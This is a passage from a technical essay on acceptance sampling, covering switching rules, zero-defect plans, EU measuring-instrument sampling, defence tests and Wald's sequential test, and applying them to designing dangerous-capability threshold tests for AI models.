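| 2% | 96.0% | 75.9% | 94.7% | 188 |
| 3% | 82.6% | 48.1% | 54.5% | 16 |
| 4% | 61.6% | 25.9% | 26.1% | 5.6 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 3.4 |
| 7.4% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2 |

The scheme accepts about 95% of lots that are 2% defective and about 10% of lots that are 5.3% defective. A single plan would need a sample roughly twice as large to match those rates.

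The stopping rule makes the scheme harsher in practice than it appears from the table. A supplier whose process stays at 5% defective submits about nine lots on average before inspection stops, and only about two of them pass.

### What happens to an isolated lot

The scheme's curve is a long-run average, so it doesn't apply to the first lot or to a buyer who wants only one. Under quick switching, the first lot from a process at 8% defective has a 52% chance of being accepted, the second 36%, the third 31% and the fourth 29%.

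A single lot from a process at 5% defective is inspected only under the normal plan, so it passes 40% of the time rather than 12%. In both the 1963 and 1989 editions, the Department of Defense cautioned buyers of isolated lots to choose a plan by its limiting quality, another name for the LTPD. A buyer who wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting product that is 5% defective could use (184, 5), which requires inspecting 59 more items than the normal plan and still accepts 94% of lots at the AQL. ISO has a separate standard for isolated lots, ISO 2859-2.

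The buyer's risk is even greater if quality drops after a long run of good lots. If the process slips to 7.4% defective, the first lot made afterward has a 69% chance of passing under the reduced plan for these lots, compared with 9% under normal inspection. The designers accepted this risk because they expected a supplier with ten good lots and steady production to keep making good ones.

### Is a series of AI models a stream of lots?

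ISO restricts its scheme to a continuing series of lots from "one producer using one production process", and requires separate treatment for each process if there are several. Successive AI models usually fail this condition because the developer changes the data, the training method and the amount of computing power between releases, largely to make the next model more capable. A developer that tests each new model against the same capability threshold therefore usually cannot justify giving a lenient test at first and relying on switching to catch a problem over several releases.

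The rules for relaxing inspection are therefore the least suitable for AI. They work for a steady process because a lot is probably similar to the ten that passed before it, but after ten models pass a test of hacking ability, the eleventh may be the first to cross the threshold. Using a smaller test at that point would be like using the reduced plan on a process whose quality has just dropped.

Switching is also too slow. In the military example, a process at twice the AQL stays on normal inspection for 16 lots on average. A developer releasing four models a year would need four years to submit 16. Even a single missed crossing may be serious.

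For a threshold decision, it is therefore better to treat a new model as an isolated lot and use a rule that meets the missed-crossing target for that model alone. Earlier results can still justify a stricter rule. If the previous model came close to the cutoff, the evaluator could lower the cutoff for its successor or add attempts. The Markov formulas would not give the resulting risks, however, because the true success rate is changing.

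Repeated tests of one unchanged model come from a single process, but the evaluator gains little from switching because they can pool the attempts from all the tests and apply one larger plan. Successive versions of a deployed model resemble a stream of lots if each update barely affects the ability being tested, but the evaluator would need evidence of that before relaxing the test.

### Deming's objection

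Deming argued that sampling lots from a stable process wastes money. In such a process, every item has the same probability p of being defective, independently of the others, so the number of defects in a sample gives no information about the rest of the lot.

When a process runs steadily at 3% defective, inspectors using (125, 5) on lots of 2,000 reject 17% of them. The 1,875 uninspected items contain an average of 56 defective items in both rejected and accepted lots, because only chance in the sampling determines which lots are rejected.

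Deming's alternative was to inspect either everything or nothing, depending on cost. If inspecting an item costs $k_1$ and letting a defective one through costs $k_2$, full inspection is cheaper when the fraction defective p is above $k_1/k_2$, and no inspection is cheaper when p is below it. With an inspection cost of $1 and a loss of $50 per defect, the break-even point is 2%. Without inspection, the average cost per item is 75 cents at 1.5% defective and $1.50 at 3%. Sampling mixes the two policies, so for a known, stable p it always costs more than the better one. According to Marash, the AQL was originally a similar break-even point, below which finding defects in use cost less than screening for them.

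The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the buyer knows p and knows it will stay the same. Buyers often learn both from samples. If some lots are 1% defective and others 10%, the sample helps tell them apart. The switching rules exist to detect when a process has become worse. According to NIST, Dodge distinguished acceptance sampling, which decides about the lot at hand, from "acceptance quality control", his term for the 1942 system as a whole. That system was meant to protect the consumer and encourage producers to control their processes. *Using MIL-STD-105 As a Process Control Procedure* (Chirico, 2018) calls the standard "misunderstood and misapplied".

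Another reply is that some buyers lack the bargaining power to demand process control. In the early 1980s Ford required its suppliers to prove that their processes were under statistical control, and it bought enough parts to insist. *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that a small manufacturer with suppliers on several continents can't do this, but it can inspect what arrives and return bad lots. The cost of returned lots then gives suppliers a reason to improve.

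Industry has nevertheless moved toward Deming's position. Göb and colleagues report that routine sampling of finished goods has been disappearing for decades, though it continues in pharmaceuticals, medical devices and food, where regulators require it. They also object that buyers who follow the traditional standards judge each lot without using what they already know. They propose estimating a prior distribution for p from past samples, or from expert opinion where the records are poor, and then reporting the probability that a lot conforms. Evaluators of a new AI model would have to rely more on expert opinion, since most of the past samples come from different models.

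Deming's objection is weaker against AI capability tests than against factory inspection. A model with fixed weights, tested under fixed conditions, may be a very stable process, but the evaluator doesn't know its success rate, p, and is testing to find out whether p is above or below the threshold. Twenty attempts provide evidence about p, even though someone who already knew p would learn nothing from them about the twenty-first. The objection would apply to an evaluator who already knew p and kept testing batches of the model's attempts to decide which batches were safe.

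### MIL-STD-1916 and acceptance on zero defects

The Department of Defense began moving away from prescribed sampling before it cancelled 105E. The 1963 edition was mandatory for the armed services, but in 1989 the department told the writers of military specifications not to require particular sampling plans, AQLs or LTPDs. It also said that the tables did not suit products with defect rates measured in parts per million.

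In 1996 the Department of Defense issued *MIL-STD-1916*, which is intended for contracts "in place of AQL-based sampling documents". It emphasizes process control and quality systems, which prevent defects during production, but it also includes sampling plans for buyers who still need them. Every plan for counting defective items has an acceptance number of zero. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the reason is that an organization committed to continuous improvement would not want a plan that allows for some level of defects. 105D had already let the government reject any lot if the sample contained a single critical defect, meaning one likely to make the product dangerous or stop a major weapon from working.

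MIL-STD-1916 retains switching rules, so it too relies partly on a supplier's record. Fortini reports that it was briefly inactivated in 2014 but is still in effect. The AQL tables remain in use alongside it, and since 2008 the cancellation notice for 105E has recommended either MIL-STD-1916 or Z1.4 (Vandenbemden, 2024, *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4*).

A plan with an acceptance number of zero can reject many acceptable lots, as manufacturers feared during the war. With a sample of 125 and a process at 1.5% defective, such a plan would accept only 15% of lots, while the (125, 5) plan accepts 99%.

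## One required level or two: European measuring instruments and US defence tests

The Bell tables fix the end of the OC curve that protects the buyer, and the military tables fix the end that protects the supplier. A requirement can also specify a point at each end, as European law does for measuring instruments. Other requirements give a single figure, such as a 90% success rate, and the tester must decide whether a system exactly at that figure should pass.

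### Two points in European law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), usually called the Measuring Instruments Directive, covers water, gas and electricity meters, weighing machines, taximeters and similar devices. Under two of its procedures, modules F and F1, an independent inspector known as a notified body checks the instruments before they go on sale. The manufacturer chooses whether the inspector tests every instrument or a random sample from each lot. If a lot passes, all its instruments are approved except any in the sample that failed. The inspector must keep failed lots off the market and may stop using sampling if lots fail often.

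Annex II requires the sampling system to ensure "a level of quality corresponding to a probability of acceptance of 95 %", with non-conformity below 1% at that level. It also requires non-conformity below 7% at the level where the probability of acceptance is 5%. These look like an AQL of 1% and an LTPD of 7%, with both risks at 5%.

The 7% clause is fairly clear: lots that are 7% defective may pass at most 5% of the time. The 1% clause has two readings that lead to different plans.

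### The older reading

WELMEC, an association of European authorities that oversee measuring instruments, advises inspectors on how to apply the directive. Its *Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018) requires the OC curve to pass to the left of both points. This follows the directive's wording closely. The quality level at which lots pass 95% of the time must be less than 1% defective. Since the curve falls as quality worsens, lots that are exactly 1% defective must pass less than 95% of the time.

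The result is a minimum for the producer's risk instead of a maximum. The guide takes its plans from ISO 2859-1, starting with (50, 0) for lots of 51 to 500 and ending with (1250, 14) for lots above 500,000. According to the guide, (50, 0) carries a producer's risk of about 40% and is suggested for manufacturers whose own controls leave very few defects.

Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, expressed this reading as equations and searched for the smallest samples that satisfy them. For very large lots he found (42, 0), (66, 1) and (88, 2). He also objected to how the recommended sample size grows with lot size. The plan for lots of 150,001 to 500,000 is (800, 10), which has a 5% chance of accepting a lot that is 2.1% defective, although the directive requires that limit only at 7% defective.

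### The argument for bounding both risks

Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, proposed that lots at 1% defective or better should pass at least 95% of the time, and lots at 7% or worse at most 5% of the time. This is a hypothesis test with a gap between its two hypotheses:

$$H_0: p\le 1\%,\qquad H_A: p\ge 7\%,\qquad \alpha\le 5\%,\quad \beta\le 5\%$$

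For very large lots, the smallest plan that meets both limits is (109, 3). The binomial formula gives these results for it and for Müller's three plans:

| Plan | Reading | Rejects lots 1% defective | Accepts lots 3% defective | Accepts lots 7% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (42, 0) | Older | 34.4% | 28% | 4.8% |
| (66, 1) | Older | 14.1% | 41% | 5.0% |
| (88, 2) | Older | 5.9% | 51% | 4.9% |
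| (109, 3) | Both risks bounded | 2.4% | 59% | 4.8% |

For very large lots, no plan satisfies both readings unless its curve passes exactly through the 1% point. The plan (88, 2) fails the newer reading because its producer's risk is slightly above 5%. The plan (109, 3) fails the older one because it accepts too many lots that are 1% defective (97.6%).

The problem with the older reading is clearest in small lots. Suppose an inspector tests all 100 instruments in a lot and allows one defect. The inspector then knows the lot's true quality and can't make a mistake. But a lot with one defect always passes, and the older reading forbids the procedure because it caps that lot's chance of acceptance at 95%. Klauenberg and colleagues also argue that the older reading leaves manufacturers unprotected because it sets no upper limit on the producer's risk.

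They say their version preserves consumers' interests at the previous level. That is true for lots that are 7% defective, but a lot that is 3% defective has a 59% chance of passing under (109, 3), compared with 28% to 51% under the older plans. Whether this matters depends on whether the legislators were indifferent to quality between 1% and 7% defective, which is unclear from the directive's text.

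### A plan for a lot of 258

The older reading is also ambiguous for finite lots, because only certain percentages defective are possible. A lot of 258 instruments can't be exactly 1% or 7% defective, because two defective instruments make 0.8% and three make 1.2%, while 18 make 6.98% and 19 make 7.4%. The OC curve for such a lot is really a set of separate dots, and whether it lies to the left of a given point depends on how someone joins them.

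The hypothesis test does not require joining the points of the operating characteristic curve. The inspector checks the producer's risk at two defects, the most a lot can have without exceeding 1%, and the consumer's risk at 19, the fewest that reach 7%. Klauenberg and colleagues find that the smallest suitable plan is (57, 1), which rejects a lot with two defects 4.8% of the time and accepts a lot with 19 defects 4.9% of the time. A lot with 18 defects would pass 6.2% of the time, but the rule permits this because its defect rate is 6.98%, which is below 7%.

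This plan works only for lots of about that size. Applied to a continuing process, (57, 1) would reject 11.1% of the time at 1% defective and accept 8.5% of the time at 7%, exceeding both limits. An AI model can make any number of attempts, so an evaluator with a lower level of 1% and an upper level of 7% would need the plan for very large lots. The evaluator would run 109 attempts and declare a crossing at four or more successes, with a false alarm rate of 2.4% at the lower level and a missed-crossing rate of 4.8% at the upper level.

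### What changed in the guidance and in the law

WELMEC has since adopted the newer reading. Its revised guide (WELMEC, 2023) limits both risks to 5%, gives (109, 3) as the best plan for lots above 14,286, and cites the two research papers. The WELMEC committee approved the revision in May 2024 (Klenovsky, 2024, *Resolutions Session B*), and WELMEC's *Guides* lists the 2018 guide as a former version.

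The guide is only advisory, and the wording of the law has not changed. Klauenberg and colleagues had suggested a small amendment so that the probability of acceptance would be "no less than 95%" at 1% non-conformity or better and "no more than 5%" at 7% or worse. EUbusiness' *EU Council approves new requirements for car chargers* reports that the Council approved amendments in February 2026. But the European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2014/32/EU* (2026) covers matters such as vehicle chargers, hydrogen and smart meters, and does not change Annex II.

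Klauenberg and colleagues also question whether one pair of levels suits every instrument. A faulty power meter in a nuclear plant can do more harm than a faulty measuring cup in a fast-food restaurant, so they suggest letting the levels and risks vary with the possible damage. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would set different levels for different capabilities. For each capability, the developer can avoid the directive's ambiguity by writing the requirement as two inequalities. The rule must declare a crossing at most a stated share of the time for any model at or below p0, and at least a stated share of the time for any model at or above p1.

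### Defence requirements with one level

US defence requirements often contain a single figure. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013) examined the consequences for a test-planning centre at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Some requirements have two figures, an "objective" and a lower "threshold", but Truett reports that testers design mainly for the threshold.

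Suppose a system must succeed 90% of the time, so a defect is a failure, as in ordinary inspection. If 90% is the only level, it has to serve as both the performance that should pass and the performance that should fail. The producer's risk is the chance that a system at 90% fails the test, and the consumer's risk is the chance that a system at 90% passes it. One of these must happen, so

$$\alpha+\beta=\bigl[1-P_a(10\%)\bigr]+P_a(10\%)=1$$

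Any change to the plan that lowers one risk raises the other by the same amount.

The traditional approach is to assume that the system falls short until the test shows otherwise, and to keep the consumer's risk low. With 50 trials, allowing one failure gives a consumer's risk of 3.4%, and allowing two gives 11.2%. The producer's risk at 90% is 96.6% or 88.8%, respectively. Truett points out that better systems also do badly, although failing a system that meets only the bare minimum may not seem unfair. The table compares a limit of two failures with a limit of six, one of his suggestions for a tester who wants to pass systems at 90% and fail systems at 80%.

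| True success rate | Passes with at most 2 failures in 50 | Passes with at most 6 failures in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 54% | 99% |
| 90% | 11% | 77% |
| 85% | 1.4% | 36% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 10% |

Under the stricter limit of two failures, a system with half the permitted failure rate passes 54% of the time, and with a limit of one failure it passes 28% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing with two failures allowed, a supplier would have to build a system that succeeds about 98.3% of the time, far above the stated requirement.

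More trials make systems above 90% more likely to pass, but not a system at 90%. With 200 trials and 14 failures allowed, a system at 95% passes 92% of the time, while a system at 90% still passes only 9% of the time. No sample size can make the risk of passing and the risk of failing both small for systems at the same level.

### The indifference zone and the number of trials

Truett's remedy is to ask both "what do I want to pass" and "what do I want to fail". The gap between the answers is the indifference zone, and its width largely determines the cost of the test.

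An approximate formula shows how. In n trials, the number of defects has a mean of np and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and for large n its distribution is close to a bell curve. To keep the producer's risk at α, the cutoff must lie $z_\alpha$ standard deviations above the mean for a process at p0. To keep the consumer's risk at β, it must lie $z_\beta$ standard deviations below the mean for a process at p1. The value of z is 0.84 for a risk of 20%, 1.28 for 10% and 1.64 for 5%. Setting the two expressions for the cutoff equal gives

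$$np_0+z_\alpha\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}=np_1-z_\beta\sqrt{np_1(1-p_1)}$$

and solving for n gives

$$n\approx\left[\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right]^2$$

Halving the width of the zone roughly quadruples the number of trials, because the width is squared in the denominator. The table shows approximate numbers of trials when p0 is 10% defective.

| Upper level p1 | Trials, both risks 10% | Trials, both risks 5% |
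|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 133 |
| 15% | 284 | 467 |
| 12.5% | 1,045 | 1,722 |
| 11% | 6,170 | 10,160 |

As p1 approaches p0, the number of trials grows without limit. A requirement with one level is the extreme case.

Exact plans need somewhat more trials than the formula gives. At 10% risks, Truett's software gives (86, 12) for 10% against 20% defective and (288, 35) for 10% against 15%. The formula is less accurate when defects are rare, giving 95 trials instead of 109 for the directive's levels. It helps in judging whether a test would need too many trials, but an evaluator should check the final plan with the binomial distribution.

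Truett also considers a tester who can run only 50 trials, not the 86 that the (86, 12) plan requires. Raising both risks to 15% gives (59, 8), which is still too many trials. Instead lowering the performance that should fail from 80% to 75% gives (40, 6), which leaves ten trials unused. If the tester keeps the original performance levels and uses all 50 trials, a limit of six failures gives a producer's risk of 23% and a consumer's risk of 10.3%, and a limit of seven gives 12.2% and 19%. Truett recommends letting the people in charge choose among such options after seeing the costs and risks of each. He notes that many defence tests use a type I risk, the α discussed below, as high as 20%, and says he would be uncomfortable as a supplier who met the requirement but had a one-in-five chance of failing.

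The rule of 10 successes in 20 attempts did poorly with p0 at 40% and p1 at 60%. By the same calculation, limiting false alarms to 5% and missed crossings to 10% at those levels would take about 50 attempts.

All these numbers hold only if the success rate is the same in every trial. Truett restricts the method to a task performed repeatedly under the same conditions, so a defence tester can't simply pool trials from different kinds of mission. An AI evaluator who pools attempts at different tasks needs to be similarly careful.

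### Which hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt

A null hypothesis is the claim a tester keeps unless the data give strong evidence against it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and testers usually fix the chance of that error first, often at 5% or 10%. The chance of a type II error, which is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, then depends on the sample size and the cutoff. The choice of null hypothesis therefore determines which party has a guaranteed limit on its risk.

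In factory inspection, the null hypothesis is that the lot meets the AQL, so the guaranteed limit applies to the producer's risk. In the traditional defence approach, the null hypothesis is that the system doesn't meet the requirement, so the limit applies to the consumer's risk. Truett warns that α and β swap meanings between the two settings, which confuses people when nobody states the hypotheses.

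With 50 trials, a single required level of 90% and a 10% limit on type I errors, the starting assumption has a large effect. A tester who assumes that the system is inadequate passes it only with one failure or none, while a tester who assumes that it is adequate fails it only with nine or more. With two to eight failures, the first tester fails the system and the second passes it, although the requirement and the data are the same.

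The same thing happens with an AI threshold stated as a 50% success rate and tested with 20 attempts. If the evaluator assumes that the model is below the threshold and limits type I errors to 5%, declaring a crossing takes 15 successes. The test then misses a model with a true success rate of 70% in 58% of cases. If the evaluator assumes that the model has crossed, six successes are enough to keep that verdict under the same limit, and a model with a true success rate of 30% causes a false alarm in 58% of tests. A developer who publishes one level, as Anthropic did in the cutoff for hard software tasks that a later section examines, should therefore also state which assumption the test starts from.

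Specifying two levels makes the choice of null hypothesis less important. Klauenberg and colleagues note that when both risks have the same limit, swapping the hypotheses gives an equivalent test. In the AI example, an evaluator who specifies 30% and 70% instead of 50% can use the cutoff of 10 from earlier, which keeps both risks within 5%.

### Plans that allow no defects

A zero-defect plan, (n, 0), rejects on a single defect. It has the smallest sample for any given LTPD and consumer's risk, and its size is easy to derive. To keep the probability of acceptance, $(1-p)^n$, at or below β when the true rate is p1, the inspector needs

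$$(1-p_1)^n\le\beta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-p_1)}$$

For a rate of 1% and a consumer's risk of 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the plan needs 299 trials. For small p, the number of trials is close to 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. Excluding a rate of 10% takes 29 trials, 7% takes 42 (the smallest plan under the older reading of the directive), and 0.1% takes 2,995.

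People often say that 299 trials without a defect exclude a defect rate of 1% "with 95% confidence". This means that a process with a defect rate of 1% or more would produce at least one defect in at least 95% of such tests, not that the tested process has a 95% probability of having a rate below 1%.

Zero-defect plans are poor at separating good from bad. When defects are rare, the probability of acceptance depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of defects in the sample. For each acceptance number, one value of np gives 95% acceptance and a larger value gives 5%. The ratio of the larger value to the smaller is the smallest ratio of p1 to p0 that the plan can distinguish with both risks at 5%.

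| Acceptance number c | np for 95% acceptance | np for 5% acceptance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 3.00 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 4.74 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 6.30 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 7.75 | 5.7 |

With an acceptance number of c = 0, the bad level has to be 58 times the good one at any sample size, because a larger sample lowers both levels in proportion. The directive's levels are a factor of seven apart, so an inspector of large lots needs an acceptance number of at least three, which is why the best plan is (109, 3).

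Müller suggests choosing c according to costs. If the manufacturer knows that the lot is free of defects, (42, 0) is the obvious choice because it is the cheapest plan and can't reject a perfect lot. It may also suit products that are cheap to make but expensive to inspect. When products are expensive and inspection is cheap, a larger sample with c = 2 saves good lots worth more than the extra inspection costs. A lot of fewer than 100 items that meets the 1% level has no defects, so a zero-defect plan never wrongly rejects it.

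### When any single success counts as a crossing

An AI developer might decide that one success on a dangerous task, in any number of attempts, counts as a crossing. This is a zero-defect plan. Its crossing curve is $1-(1-p)^n$, and with 299 attempts it looks like this:

| True success rate per attempt | Verdict "crossed" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 200 | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
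| 1 in 50 | 99.8% |

The rule's strictness depends on n, the number of attempts. With only 20 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate would go undetected 82% of the time, and a clean result would exclude only rates above about 14%. A policy that sets the threshold at "any success" without giving a number of attempts sets no particular standard, because a developer could make it more lenient by testing less.

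Related attempts also weaken the test. With the families of 25 similar prompts described earlier, the evaluator would need about 1,017 attempts to get as much evidence as 299 independent attempts would give.

If a success rate of 1 in 1,000 is harmless, the rule gives too many false alarms, at 26%. The evaluator can reduce them without weakening detection at 1% by allowing a success or two and making more attempts:

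| Attempts | Successes allowed | Missed crossings at 1% | False alarms at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 3% |

The lower false alarm rate requires extra attempts. When a model is capable, the single-success rule needs fewer attempts because the evaluator can stop at the first success. The next section covers reducing attempts by stopping early.

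The single-success rule works best when a model below the threshold can't succeed at all. Then p0 is zero, and only a mistake in the test can cause a false alarm. But even if a grader wrongly passes only one failed attempt in 1,000, a model with no ability gets the verdict "crossed" in 26% of tests of 299 attempts. The evaluator should therefore check that a single success is real before acting on it.

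A confirmed success shows that the model can do the task at least sometimes, but a run of failures only puts an upper limit on its success rate. The more attempts someone misusing the model could make, the lower that limit needs to be. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If that would be dangerous, p1 should be 0.1% or lower, and the evaluator needs at least 2,995 attempts without a success.

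## Wald's sequential test and the cost of repeated testing

The plans described so far fix the number of trials in advance, but the last few trials often can't change the verdict. Under (86, 12), the plan that separates success rates of 10% and 20% with both risks at 10%, the verdict is settled as soon as there are 13 successes or 74 failures. An evaluator who stops at that point, which inspectors call curtailment, gets exactly the same operating characteristic curve from an average of 81 trials at a true rate of 10%, or 64 at 20%. Larger savings are possible if the evaluator uses the early results to decide how many more trials to run.

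### Double sampling

The two-stage alternative to (125, 5) in the military tables is an example of double sampling, which Dodge and Romig worked out in 1929. For lots of 1,000, *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares the single plan (134, 3) with a double plan that uses samples of 88. Under the double plan, the inspector accepts the lot if the first sample has at most one defect and rejects it if there are four or more. With two or three defects, the inspector takes another 88 items and accepts the lot if the two samples together contain at most four.

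The expected number of items inspected is the average sample number:

$$\text{ASN}=88+88\times P(\text{2 or 3 defects in the first sample})$$

For a lot that is 1% defective, the second sample is necessary 21% of the time, so the average is 106 items.

| | Single plan | Double plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts lots 1% defective | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| Accepts lots 5% defective | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Average items, 1% defective | 134 | 106 |
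| Average items, 2.8% defective | 134 | 132 |
| Average items, 5% defective | 134 | 113 |

The saving nearly disappears at around 2.8% defective, where half of all first samples are inconclusive. Multiple sampling plans divide the inspection further, for example into as many as six samples of 46. These plans are hard to use when results come slowly, as with microbiological tests on food, which can take two or three days for each sample.

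### The probability ratio

Abraham Wald took the idea to its limit with a test that allows a decision after every item. He belonged to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, which worked on military problems during the Second World War. Its other members included the economist Milton Friedman and the statisticians Harold Hotelling and Leonard Savage (Conversable Economist, *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis*, 2020). Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

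The test compares how well the two levels explain the results so far. After n trials with x successes, the likelihood ratio is

$$\lambda_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-x}$$

With p0 at 10% and p1 at 20%, each success doubles the likelihood ratio and each failure multiplies it by 8/9. The evaluator declares a crossing when the ratio reaches an upper boundary B, declares "not crossed" when it falls to a lower boundary A, and otherwise runs another trial.

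The boundaries follow from the two risks. Any sequence of results that ends in "crossed" is at least B times as probable at p1 as at p0. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β on one side and α on the other, so 1 − β ≥ Bα. The same argument for the lower boundary gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities:

$$B=\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad A=\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both risks at 10%, the boundaries are 9 and 1/9. The ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary, so the actual risks differ a little from 10%. The inequalities ensure that neither risk exceeds 11.1% and that the two risks add up to at most 20%.

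### Two stopping lines

Taking logarithms turns the boundaries into parallel straight lines on a graph of successes against trials. A success adds ln 2 = 0.693 to the log of the ratio, and a failure subtracts ln(9/8) = 0.118. The evaluator continues as long as

$$-\ln 9<0.693\,x-0.118\,(n-x)<\ln 9$$

Collecting the terms in x and dividing by 0.811, the sum of the two step sizes, gives

$$0.145\,n-2.71<x<0.145\,n+2.71$$

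An evaluator can work out the whole rule before the first attempt and follow it with a table.

| Attempts so far | "Not crossed" if successes are at most | "Crossed" if successes are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6 |
| 40 | 3 | 9 |
| 60 | 6 | 12 |
| 80 | 8 | 15 |
| 100 | 11 | 18 |

Four successes in a row at the start end the test, as do 19 failures in a row.

### The average sample number

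Wald found the average length of the test from a simple identity. If Z is the change in the log of the ratio on one trial and N is the number of trials, then

$$E(N)\,E(Z)=E(\ln\lambda_N)$$

For a model at 10%, the log likelihood ratio changes by an average of 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.118 = −0.0367 per trial. It ends near +2.197 one time in ten and near −2.197 the other nine, so its average end point is −1.758. Dividing the average end point by the average change gives about 48 trials. For a model at 20%, the average change is +0.0444 and the average end point is +1.758, which gives about 40 trials.

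At a success rate of 14.5%, which is the slope of the lines, the average change per step is zero, so the first identity can't be used to find E(N). A second identity, which uses squares, gives E(N) as the squared distance to a boundary divided by the variance of one step. This is 2.197² / 0.0816, or about 59.

| True success rate | Verdict "crossed" | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 28 |
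| 10% | 10% | 48 |
| 14.5% | 50% | 59 |
| 20% | 90% | 40 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 17 |

The fixed plan needs 86 attempts in every row. These averages are Wald's approximations, which ignore the jump past the boundary, so the true averages are a few attempts higher. In its standard for sequential plans, ISO (2006) recalculated the lines so that the plans meet their stated risks exactly.

The length of a single test varies widely. For a model near 14.5%, more than one test in five runs past 86 attempts. According to Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Wald suggested setting a maximum number of attempts and, if a test reaches it, choosing the verdict that fits the results better, but this changes the risks unless the maximum is very high.

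### Where the test is optimal

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or smaller risks has a lower average sample number than Wald's at p0 or at p1. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to accept more attempts at one level to get fewer at the other. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* reports a reduction in average sample number of 50% or more in many cases, compared with a fixed sample. In the example above, the reduction is 44% at p0 and 54% at p1.

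The theorem doesn't cover true success rates other than p0 and p1, and a developer whose models are gradually improving is likely to test one with a rate between them at some point. At such rates, Wald's test can take longer on average than a fixed plan if the required risks are very small. With the same two levels and both risks at 0.1%, Wald's formula gives an average of about 188 attempts at 10% and 155 at 20%, but 584 at 14.5%. A fixed plan would need about 470. Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore asked which test has the smallest worst-case average number of attempts. Gary Lorden later found an approximate answer that runs two one-sided tests at once, each against a third success rate between p0 and p1.

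The theorem also requires independent trials. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* gives the same condition, and suggests counting an item simply as good or bad if one fault in it could cause others. Related prompts also undermine independence in AI tests. A few successes on near-identical prompts could push the ratio over the boundary while providing little more evidence than one success.

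### Errors in annotated datasets

In 2024, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* applied single, double and sequential plans to labelled data. The researchers, from TU Darmstadt and Apple, believed they were the first to investigate acceptance sampling for this purpose. They set two standards. The strict one has a producer's risk of 1% at 1% wrong labels and a consumer's risk of 10% at 3% wrong labels. The relaxed one has a producer's risk of 5% at 2% wrong labels and a consumer's risk of 20% at 5% wrong labels.

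In average sample number curves calculated for batches of 1,000, curtailed sequential sampling needed the fewest inspections overall, about half as many as estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. Double sampling usually saved no inspections over single sampling unless the inspector also curtailed it.

They then simulated each plan 1,000 times on two datasets with known errors. In CoNLL 2003, 6.4% of sentences contain at least one wrongly labelled name. In IMDB, 2.0% of texts have the wrong sentiment label. The table shows the average number of items inspected.

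| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double, curtailed | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential | 92 | 92 | 627 | 620 |
| Sequential, curtailed | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |

CoNLL's error rate is above the upper level of either standard, so sequential sampling rejects it quickly, with 84% fewer inspections than the single plan under the strict standard. IMDB's error rate is midway between the strict levels, where the reduction is only 32%, even with curtailment. The figure of 620 for IMDB under the relaxed standard is suspicious because Wald's formula gives about 110 for an error rate of 2%. The cause is more likely to be the software or the table than the method.

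The study's saving of "up to 50%" is relative to confidence intervals, which also estimate the error rate. The saving depends partly on the precision the researchers required, which was plus or minus one point under the strict standard and two under the relaxed one. They left trials in working annotation projects to others.

### Retesting until a model passes

Sequential tests save attempts by planning when to stop. Unplanned repetition changes the curve instead. Suppose a test misses a crossing 10% of the time, and a developer who gets the verdict "crossed" may test the model again, up to five times in all, and keep the first pass. The model has to fail all five tests for the crossing to stand, so the developer misses it with probability

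$$1-0.9^5=41\%$$

If any declared crossing is final but the developer keeps testing, false alarms accumulate in the same way. With a 10% risk on each test, five tests give at least one false alarm 41% of the time. In general, if one test declares a crossing with probability C, the first policy changes this to $C^k$ over k tests and the second to $1-(1-C)^k$. For the (86, 12) plan and five tests:

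| True success rate | One test | Any pass is final | Any crossing is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | under 0.1% | 36% |
| 15% | 53% | 4% | 98% |
| 20% | 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Under the first policy, the developer has a 90% chance of catching a model only if its true success rate is at least about 23.5%, instead of 20%. A published cutoff of 13 successes in 86 would therefore mislead readers who didn't know about the retests.

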